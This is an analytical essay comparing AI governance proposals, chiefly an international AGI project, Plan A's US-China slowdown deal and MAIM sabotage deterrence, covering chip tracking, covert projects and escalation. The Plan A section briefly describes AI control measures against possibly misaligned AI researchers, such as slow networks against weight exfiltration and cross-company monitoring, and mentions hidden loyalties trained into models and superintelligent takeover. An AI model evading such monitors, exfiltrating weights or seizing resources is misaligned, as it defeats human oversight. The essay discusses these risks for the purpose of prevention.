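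Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) assumes that alignment is achievable, so the first AGI would obey whoever governs the project. After a large enough intelligence explosion, those people could effectively become a world government. A single country or company in that position might become a dictatorship, whereas a coalition of democracies would have members who could object. A related plan, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, also responds to the risk that unelected people will hold power. It combines MAGIC-style central control of compute with MAIM's threat of sabotage.

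Forethought also worries that an international project might be slow and bureaucratic, fall behind its competitors, or lose control of its AI through incompetence. Giving the US a majority of the votes should speed up most decisions, although the main purpose is to make the plan acceptable to the US. According to the overview of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefit comes from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions.

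Under Forethought's proposal, the compute limit would be 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts because a project with a big lead could pause at crucial moments, even if only for a few months at a time. That trade is sensible if a few months are enough to fix whatever has gone wrong, but if alignment takes decades, the project would only reach the dangerous point earlier.

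Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* goes further and criticises monopolies on all frontier training, because they also block useful systems such as AI for forecasting or negotiating treaties. It would give the project a monopoly only on large training runs that aim to automate AI research and chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could continue all other training. Forethought acknowledges the risk that someone could turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with some further training.

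### A partnership of middle powers

Countries outside the US and China have another reason to pool their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and hardware but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Oxford University's AI governance initiative hosts the memo.

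Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI compute. A country without its own frontier models could rent American or Chinese ones, but the supplier could then copy the country's data, raise prices or cut off access. Or the country could avoid relying on them and fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries avoid this choice by sharing data centres, researchers and data.

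They estimate that hardware for a leading computing cluster cost about $3 billion in 2025 and will cost about $21 billion in 2028, which is a lot for one middle power but feasible for several together. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the plan, since it includes people who left for California years ago and may not want to return.

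The blueprint proposes a partnership that would try to reach the frontier and possibly pass it, without a moratorium or a monopoly. The partnership would emphasize trustworthy AI, which its authors hope other developers would imitate. Someone who accepts the reasoning behind MAGIC would see it as another competitor in the race. A government that mainly fears dependence would accept MAGIC only with guaranteed access to whatever it built, and the Forethought project would leave most countries dependent on a system that the US largely controls.

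The plans could also conflict. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their partnership would need American chips for now. If the US joined MAGIC and the bridge powers did not, the export controls that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would cut off the partnership's supply.

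## A US-China deal to slow down: Plan A

Plan A would let existing companies keep developing AI, but the US and China would jointly decide how fast they could go. The AI Futures Project presents it as a year-by-year story in which the deal comes in 2029 and delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), lead author Thomas Larsen says the transition should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

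The people who wrote Plan A recommend it but doubt that anyone will follow it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that five of them put the chance that it is followed at between 3% and 15%. All five think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely course. Eli Lifland, one of the five, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25% chance in a race, though he has little confidence in the exact numbers. The plan also depends on superintelligence being close. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a mostly friendly review, says that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose the plan.

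### How the deal would work

In the story, China accepts an American offer because it also fears unemployment and loss of control, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that this treats China as a single actor. The reader argued that the leaders who would sign the deal might lose power under it, even if ordinary citizens became much richer. Another reader answered that losing the race to the US would endanger those leaders more.

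Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. In *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because so few companies design or make them. They find the existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, then move them all to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can inspect.

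The equipment for monitoring those sites would take a year or two to develop. Until it is ready, the countries stop all new training and only run existing models. According to Hamamoto, the search begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, it accounts for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, which is about 2,800 H100-equivalents. MIRI's agreement would require registration of any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Plan A can ignore much larger holdings because it assumes their owners could not train anything dangerous for many years.

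Training resumes in 2030 under a cap on model capability that both countries raise at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train the models and sell access to them. They must publish their research but can keep their weights private. Dozens of companies in many countries then catch up with the leaders, which makes it harder for any one company or government to use AI to seize power. Publication also lets rivals and outside auditors look for hidden loyalties that a developer might have trained into a model.

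Plan A calls for progress to come from bigger data centres rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it is public. In the story, the world's compute grows from about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 to 60 billion in 2034.

### The pause at human level

In the scenario, AI systems match the top human experts in every field by 2035, and the US and China stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. For the next few years, enormous numbers of these systems work on alignment. Governments allow superintelligence only once they are confident in the results, which happens in 2040.

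The AI systems doing the research might themselves be misaligned, so Plan A relies on "control", meaning precautions that work even against a misaligned AI. The systems would run in guarded data centres whose network connections were so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario and its introduction, says that none of this would hold a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before anyone builds one.

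A sceptical reader said he found the story hard to take seriously, and one author replied with two assumptions he thought they disagreed about. These were that control can work for systems up to about the level of the top human experts, and that alignment research would then succeed within a couple of years. The pause would have to last longer if the research took longer, and begin with weaker systems if control failed at that level.

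Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that people would use the pause well. In remarks reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that humans and AI systems working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably to give up on building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept it. Still, he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether.

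### The chips nobody finds

The pause can last only as long as nobody builds superintelligence in secret. Alexander reports that the team estimates inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the comments on the announcement, a co-author says the story's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide.

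The 1.5% and the 500,000 measure different things. The 1.5% is the share of all chips that inspectors fail to find, whoever owns them, or 3 million out of 200 million. The 500,000 belong to a single Chinese project and make up 0.25% of the world's total. Smugglers who kept no records account for many of the other missing chips, and some will have been scrapped. Alexander also applies the 98.5% that inspectors find to China's chips alone. If China owned a sixth of the world's compute, or 33 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be about 500,000.

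The project in the story is fairly small. The team estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without giving the US unambiguous evidence. At one point its median estimate was 1.5 million, before accounting for the chance that someone would discover the project later.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is over 4% of the roughly 15 million in the world at the time, and indictments and press reports document fewer than half of the smuggled chips. Inspectors under Plan A would have to track chips much better than export-control officials have. Unlike those officials, they would have access to Chinese data centres, and the Chinese government would have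 publicly agreed to help. But a government planning to cheat would know which chips were missing from all records.

One reader asked why the covert project seemed to need more than a decade, until about 2044, when an open race would have reached superintelligence about a year after the deal took full effect in 2030. An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise go to AI research, which is 200 times as much as the project has. If research speed were proportional to compute, the remaining year of work would take 200 years. If speed grew with the square root of compute, it would take roughly the 14 years given in the story.

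Better algorithms would shorten that. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year and the covert project could use every improvement, its 500,000 H100-equivalents would take just under five years to match what 100 million did in 2029. If the improvements came at half that pace, it would take just under ten. So the decade depends at least as much on slow algorithmic progress as on finding the chips.

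Plan A also predicts that detection will improve. By 2040 in the story, governments are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and better monitoring of data centres. One author thinks there is about a two-thirds chance of developing such lie detectors with the AI available during the pause. If the lie detectors didn't work, governments would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers.

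Inspectors also have to consider whether ordinary devices could be used to train a frontier model. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander cites the plan's estimate that one training run would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Small chips have too little memory and communicate too slowly to train a large model efficiently. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices and doesn't believe it could do so secretly.

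This reassurance also holds only for a limited time. If the production of phones and computers seemed likely to double, the plan would tax them through tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At present growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could make that happen sooner. Better algorithms could matter even more, because five years of threefold annual improvement would reduce the share of today's devices needed to train the same model from 5–10% to 0.02–0.04%.

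### Publishing the research

Plan A would publish nearly all AI research, which seems an odd way to slow algorithmic progress. One reader of the announcement argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that restricting giant data centres would then not help. He would let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, and make leaking it a serious crime. MIRI's agreement, which would ban much of this research, is closer to his position than to Plan A.

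Plan A's reply is partly about incentives. A company that has to give every discovery to its competitors has less reason to pay for research, so it will spend the money on data centres instead. But researchers also like to publish, and a company that lets them may attract better ones. Romeo Dean, who modelled compute for the scenario, found this objection convincing when an interviewer raised it. He conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

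Another reader saw a problem with secrecy. If only cleared American and Chinese researchers knew about an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it in a hidden facility without the other noticing. The deal would then hold only if both governments feared misalignment enough not to run the algorithm, a much stronger condition than Plan A needs at the start. The critic accepted that this would be very bad news but still preferred secrecy, because it might delay the algorithm's discovery and would keep it from everyone else.

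One author added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe. This advantage of openness matters much more if the main danger is a developer who hides a flaw or a secret loyalty than if the danger is an algorithm that anyone could run.

One reply under the LessWrong version of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* questions how likely such an algorithm is. It says that sudden improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, and asks why Plan A would make them more common. This is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but it is less reassuring over a decade in which millions of expert-level AI systems are doing research, even if regulators tell them to work on something else. Another reader raised a less dramatic possibility, that people could apply newly published methods to models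 whose weights are already public. Plan A has no means of taking those weights back.

### Limiting compute instead

A variant called Plan A* would reverse Plan A's priorities. Governments would keep most of the monitoring but restrict the supply of chips, and let algorithms improve as fast as the available hardware allowed. Its proposer thinks this would often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Plan A treats the variant as a serious competitor and concedes that it would be easier to enforce.

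One critic of Plan A uses an imaginary case to show how regulating training methods could fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method, and its new model seems slightly smarter than its rivals. An American agency with 200 employees starts investigating while also handling complaints about biased models and an offshore data centre that is harming fish. By the time the agency understands what happened, companies in several countries have copied the method. No government wants a diplomatic crisis over a model that seems only slightly better, so everyone keeps using it. The critic doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and trusts governments much more to control physical objects such as chips and factories.

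Plan A relies on regulators to hold back algorithms directly, whereas the variant assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, so that a shortage of chips slows it automatically. One commenter thinks about 90% of this progress does depend on compute, but the analysis that MIRI cites suggests that most recent innovations needed little. Both could be roughly right if the few innovations that took the most compute also mattered the most. If most of the important ideas take little compute to find, though, limiting chips would gain much less than 15 years.

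Plan A favours its own version over the variant mainly because of covert projects. Secret developers can use new algorithms they read about, but they can't get new data centres that way. Under Plan A, legal compute grows 300-fold by 2034, so 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents fall from 1/400 of the total to 1/120,000. In the variant, they would remain a much larger share, and better algorithms would make them more useful every year.

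That ratio is a good measure of safety if the fear is that either China or the US will dominate the other. It is of little use for judging the risk from misalignment, because a misaligned superintelligence in a hidden facility would be dangerous whether the rest of the world had 400 times its compute or 120,000 times. More compute elsewhere would help only if the legal AI systems were trustworthy and could stop the hidden one.

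### If the deal collapses

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A piles up "dry tinder". The deal would let the world build vastly more compute while keeping most of it out of research on more capable AI. If the deal failed, governments and companies could immediately redirect that compute, and the intelligence explosion might go much faster than it would have without a deal.

Plan A proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The US and China would each build their new data centres in a country where the other could easily reach them. In the examples Hamamoto gives from the story, China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the US and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to prevent it. China would likewise try to seize the American data centres in Mongolia, and the US would destroy those.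 A government thinking of leaving the deal would therefore expect most of its compute to be destroyed before anyone could use it.

Canadian voters might object to hosting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they learned that Canada was chosen because the US could easily attack it. A more basic problem is that a series of small violations might go unanswered. By 2035 in the story, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by economic value. The prospect of losing that would discourage a government from breaking the deal openly, but it would also make the other government reluctant to retaliate for anything less. One commenter makes a similar point from the history of arms control, where countries have usually cheated quietly and stayed below the level that would provoke a response.

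Davidson's objection has less force if the economy grows more slowly than in Plan A, because there would be much less idle compute to redirect. Plan A has real GDP growing by about 50% in 2032, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute compared to fantasy, according to Hamamoto. But slower growth would also make the covert project a bigger problem, since its legal rival would be smaller.

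### Plan S, the long shutdown

The scenario also includes Plan S, an indefinite halt to training more capable AI that would work much like MIRI's agreement. Plan A is sympathetic to Plan S and says the halt might even be better than its own proposal.

They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to break down eventually. Lifland estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that it will dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If that happened after three years of Plan A, researchers would have spent those years learning from increasingly capable systems and getting useful work out of them. After three years of Plan S, they would have gained time but much less knowledge. Lifland says that if the risk of breakdown were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.

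Supporters of Plan S reply that a simple ban is harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, regulators in several countries must keep judging whether the next model is safe while companies that want to sell it press them to approve it, and a single bad judgement could be catastrophic. Plan A also brings the world close to dangerous capabilities before anyone knows how to handle them. Whether that is reckless depends on how hard misalignment is to prevent and whether control works on systems as capable as the best human experts. Someone confident that control works would choose Plan A even if the deal seemed fairly durable, while someone who thinks alignment will take 50 years would expect little benefit from five years of AI-assisted research.

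Several readers asked why a world that could agree on any of this wouldn't also dismantle the chip supply chain. One proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, the chip factories and their equipment, which would remove Davidson's tinder. If the deal then failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and they could use that time to negotiate another deal.

One author agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. In a world that had learned to live without advanced chips, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might give its owner a large advantage. Negotiations over restarting AI might still be dragging on in 2040, by which time the covert project could have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

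The reader who proposed the dismantling is less afraid of a secret project. He thinks espionage would probably uncover it, and that most chips break after about five years of use, so the project's owner would struggle to replace them. He also argues that under Plan A a superintelligence could try to take over billions of chips and an economy full of robots, whereas after a dismantling it would have to build those things where others could see and bomb them. That seems right about military power, but it is less comforting if a superintelligence could do enough harm without an industrial base, for example by designing a pathogen.

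### Chip rules and surveillance

All of these plans require governments to know where the chips are. Many critics of Plan A called this a surveillance state, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten by listing the rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone training a model would publish basic facts such as the size of the training run. The chips would eventually include software that let either the US or China halt them.

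Alexander compares the chip rules to the way the US regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register, keep the drugs secure and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't turned the country into a police state. The chip rules would affect far fewer companies. They would cover expensive chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Alexander guesses that the rules would move the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile, although a chip expert he asked gave a range of 20th to 95th. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration had already required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and certify their physical security, and hardly anyone noticed.

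The comparison is fair for the current rules, but American drug regulators don't give a rival government the power to shut down a pharmacy. The comparison also holds only while frontier training needs specialised chips. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that fully stopping chips and algorithms from improving could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", which is one reason he wants to finish the transition within a couple of decades. If university hardware became capable of training dangerous AI in 2032, governments would have to inspect much more intrusively or give up the deal.

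Alexander also points out that nobody would impose the rules until the danger was clearer, since even in the story, governments don't act until 2029. But Plan A argues that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began when AI was already automating its own development, because the secret developers would start with better models.

Alexander concedes that the plan involves one real loss of freedom, a ban on new models with public weights after 2030. Companies may stop releasing them anyway once training costs billions of dollars. In exchange, every developer would have to publish its methods, and the authors expect that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish.

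## Deterrence by sabotage: Superintelligence Strategy

Under Plan A, governments would destroy data centres only if a deal collapsed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace without a deal. They predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that makes a serious attempt at superintelligence, and that a rival who expects this will hold back.

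"Superintelligence Strategy" is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because countries could not check that others were keeping it. It also rejects a crash American project to build superintelligence first, because China would notice and respond.

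Superintelligence Strategy proposes a strategy with three parts. The first, MAIM, would use the threat of sabotage to deter great powers from bidding for dominance, though they would still compete over ordinary AI. The second, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third, competitiveness, includes making more AI chips in the US in case a war cuts off the supply from Taiwan.

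### From a rival's project to an attack

An American company could hand its research over to thousands of AI systems, which would design their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion and think it is the most likely route to an intelligence explosion.

In one scenario, Chinese spies discover that an American company is building superintelligence. If the company keeps control of it, the US may soon have weapons that China cannot resist, perhaps including some that make China's nuclear arsenal useless. If the company loses control, everyone is in danger. Both outcomes threaten the survival of China's leaders, so without needing to know which is more likely, they attack, or threaten to attack, the chips, power lines and software that the project runs on. American leaders who foresaw this would tell the company not to start, and the same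 reasoning would keep China from starting its own project.

Deterrence by sabotage works only if frontier AI projects are large enough to find and fragile enough to break. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that they are in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres so big and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

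The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made MAD stable and find all of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Under MAD, for example, a country can see missiles coming, knows who launched them, and can be confident that enough of its own will survive to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts before its rival has finished, as the US has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. This answers some of the seven points, but a saboteur still needs to know what to look for and to detect it in time.

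*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives other precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These are good evidence that governments will sabotage a weapon they fear. But none of the targets had a large nuclear arsenal to retaliate with, as both the US and China do.

### Keeping data centres vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It continues through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and ends with hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a small attack is enough.

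Superintelligence Strategy proposes several measures to make sabotage less likely to start a war. Governments would tell each other what they regard as intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people. They would accept inspections, eventually aided by AI, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running ordinary services such as chatbots. They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance.

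Leaving one's own data centres exposed to sabotage has a Cold War precedent. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a stable threat of sabotage likewise requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and disrupt it.

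Russia does not fit this symmetry. It has no leading AI project to lose, so a threat to sabotage Russian AI would hardly restrain it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete. Hendrycks and Khoja mention preventive war as an option for a country in that position if it loses hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

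### Terrorists, chips and stolen models

Deterrence assumes an opponent that wants to survive and weighs what it could lose against what it could gain. A government has territory, an economy and an army to lose. A terrorist group may have none of these and may welcome a disaster, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deny it the means to cause one rather than try to deter it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" borrows its nonproliferation method from controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium, license their sale, and require features that let a chip confirm its location. Companies would protect model weights from theft. They would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help in making a pathogen, and check the identity of customers who have a legitimate need for such knowledge.

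The two halves of the strategy require different levels of security. A laboratory should be secure enough to keep its weights from terrorists, but reassuring China requires that Chinese spies can see what the laboratory is doing and Chinese hackers can disrupt it. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should not want "cybersecurity level 5", the level meant to withstand the most capable states. The strategy therefore needs security good enough to defeat criminals and terrorists but not a superpower. Such a level may exist today, but it would disappear if AI gave small groups the hacking skills of a large intelligence agency.

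One reader who defends MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's post counts stealing model weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. But the theft also creates another copy that someone could steal, so it may reassure a superpower while making it easier for terrorists to get the weights.

Nonproliferation also gets harder as AI gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring. Chip controls would therefore have to reach smaller and smaller buyers, and deterring China does not help with this.

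### Three claims about China and the US

Delaney reduces MAIM to three claims, using the case in which the US is ahead: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone gets superintelligence, China will then attack American AI, and the US will back down rather than risk a world war. If all three are true, MAIM describes what will happen. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both this prediction and the separate conclusion that governments should want it to come true.

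Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70%, and each later claim about 60% if the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that all the claims hold.

Delaney counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so his figures imply a 42% chance of sabotage on that scale. That splits into about a 25% chance that the sabotage happens and the US backs down, and a 17% chance that it happens and the US carries on. Carrying on would not necessarily mean a world war, but it is the outcome MAIM is supposed to prevent. The estimate leaves out the best case for MAIM, in which the US never starts because it expects an attack, so China never has to make one.

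### How fast is fast enough to frighten

China's fear depends on the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal an American model. A country that close behind might simply catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, could turn a short lead into a decisive one. If research became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

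Even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralize China's nuclear deterrent. Delaney points out that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off any outside network, and that an attempt to disable every missile by exotic means might leave dozens of warheads intact. China's leaders would have to believe that American AI could overcome these obstacles, or at least be unwilling to bet that it couldn't.

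Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, disagrees more fundamentally. He wrote an early critique of MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists will still have to test discoveries, and factories will still have to make things. In his view, neither country would gain absolute power over the other at any single moment, and neither would have a good reason to start a war over AI.

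If Mazarr is right, MAIM is a drastic answer to a problem that milder measures could handle. But MAIM would fail if progress were much faster. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, warns that a recursion might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, and Delaney also thinks that would probably give China time to act. So MAIM needs an intelligence explosion that takes longer than a few weeks but is still fast enough to leave the other country helpless if it doesn't act. That range is plausible, but nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and one that began slowly might speed up.

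### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A Chinese attack on American data centres could lead to nuclear war, and China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance instead. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which suggested that the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence for MAIM. They argue that a vague threat can deter, because the US has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and yet nobody has taken down its power grid. That is a fair point, but the threat in their example deters attacks on American infrastructure, and China would have to make such attacks under MAIM.

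The RAND researchers also doubt that either side could do enough damage. As Mazarr restates their critique, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that compute is very centralised for now and that even a successful defence would delay the US and cost it money. He also notes that China could start with cyberattacks, which are already a normal part of international rivalry. Missile strikes on a rival's civilian data centres would be unusual, and a government would have to rethink its military policy before ordering them.

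Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once officials understand what is at stake, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject RAND's description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive", because they see sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. Even if they are right, deterrence depends on how the country being sabotaged sees it. An American president who considered a data centre an ordinary business would probably treat a strike on it as an attack on the US, even if China called it self-defence.

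### What the rival has to lose

Rehman and colleagues also point out that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having someone destroy it, so it may as well attempt the project.

Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 times the cost of the project, and sabotage destroys the project but does no other harm. Trying is still worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 99% chance of success. If failure also brought a punishment as large as the value of superintelligence, a chance of about 50% would be enough to deter the state. Risk-averse states would be deterred by lower chances in both cases.

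Abecassis describes the same difference in terms of deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial convinces an opponent that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it will regret succeeding. MAIM begins as denial, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deny very much. Developers watch training closely and can restore a copy saved before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games he has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, the US and China often sabotaged each other covertly and both kept advancing, only more slowly. He concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten targets beyond AI to deter a determined state, and that the risk of war would then be much higher.

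Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of improving its AI. It might choose less dangerous methods if rivals threatened to sabotage recursion in particular. If it fortified everything and refused to negotiate, other governments would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real, but they are limited to slowing the race and learning more about it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect more than that because they don't believe a state would press on at all costs if its rivals responded with threats and sabotage.

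The value of a delay depends on what people fear. If China fears a six-month US lead, sabotage that sets the US back six months removes that lead. A six-month delay helps against misalignment only if someone uses the time to make the system safe, or if the attacks can continue until it is safe.

It is also unclear whom China would be deterring, because private companies make many of the important decisions about American AI. Delaney treats the US as a single actor partly because he expects its government to take more control once attacks begin. Abecassis suggests that a government might instead let its companies continue, for fear that intervening would lose the race.

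### Red lines

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter a recursion, but in practice AI systems take over research gradually rather than in one definite event. A developer can keep a few people in charge, reduce their role each month, and never do anything that would obviously justify a missile strike. Abecassis calls this salami slicing, as do Wildeford and Delaney.

Inspections might help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. The MIRI essay objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into formal verification. This resolves the circularity as long as states can still spy on laboratories successfully.

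In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers what happens when spies misjudge a rival's AI work. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the US might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or the US might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. A government that believes missing a real threat would be fatal will accept a high risk of attacking by mistake. Its rival knows this and may strike first. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

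Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race itself, since frightened governments would spy on and sabotage each other even without MAIM. On their view, talking about red lines can only help. They are right that critics should not compare MAIM with a world in which nobody is afraid. But MAIM also involves keeping data centres easy to attack, which makes a first strike more tempting to a government that has misread the evidence. MAIM is safer than an unregulated race only if better communication and inspection reduce the danger more than this temptation adds to it.

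### Scattered chips and better algorithms

Developers might learn to train frontier models across many small sites. A saboteur would then have to get into computers of different designs, run by different organisations, whose operators could switch off the power before the damage spread. A missile attack would have to hit far more targets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The lower steps of the escalation ladder, which are meant to give everyone time to calm down, would no longer work.

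The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's post thinks governments should deliberately keep their AI projects vulnerable to attack. They might agree to keep their compute centralised, or one might threaten to attack any large underground data centre that a rival tried to build. Construction is much easier to see than an intelligence recursion. Abecassis goes further and recommends red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips and the concentration of compute. Enforcing those red lines would prevent advanced AI altogether, much as MIRI's agreement would, and countries would give up some of the technology's benefits.

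Better algorithms are harder to counter because bombing a data centre does not destroy the methods developed there. A project that lost nine-tenths of its chips but found a method ten times as efficient could do as much as before. Satellite pictures of data centres would not reveal the method either. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, whose low cost surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He wants intelligence agencies to track algorithms, new model designs and more efficient uses of data, as well as chips and data centres.

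Spies who learned enough about an algorithm to recognise the danger might also learn enough to copy it. This could restore the balance between two governments that mainly feared each other's dominance. It would also leave both able to build a system that neither knew how to control.

### Governments that don't believe it

Under MAIM, a government would have to risk war over a technology that doesn't exist yet. Delaney thinks a larger share of influential people in China than in the US doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might put its effort into other approaches and fail to respond to the American project. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound disadvantage. MAIM would have nothing to deter if no such moment comes.

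Hendrycks and Khoja think critics underestimate national security officials. They argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that military hackers will routinely prepare attacks on data centres. That is probably true, but preparing an attack is much less risky than ordering one, and political leaders would need to be far more certain to give the order than analysts would to write the plan.

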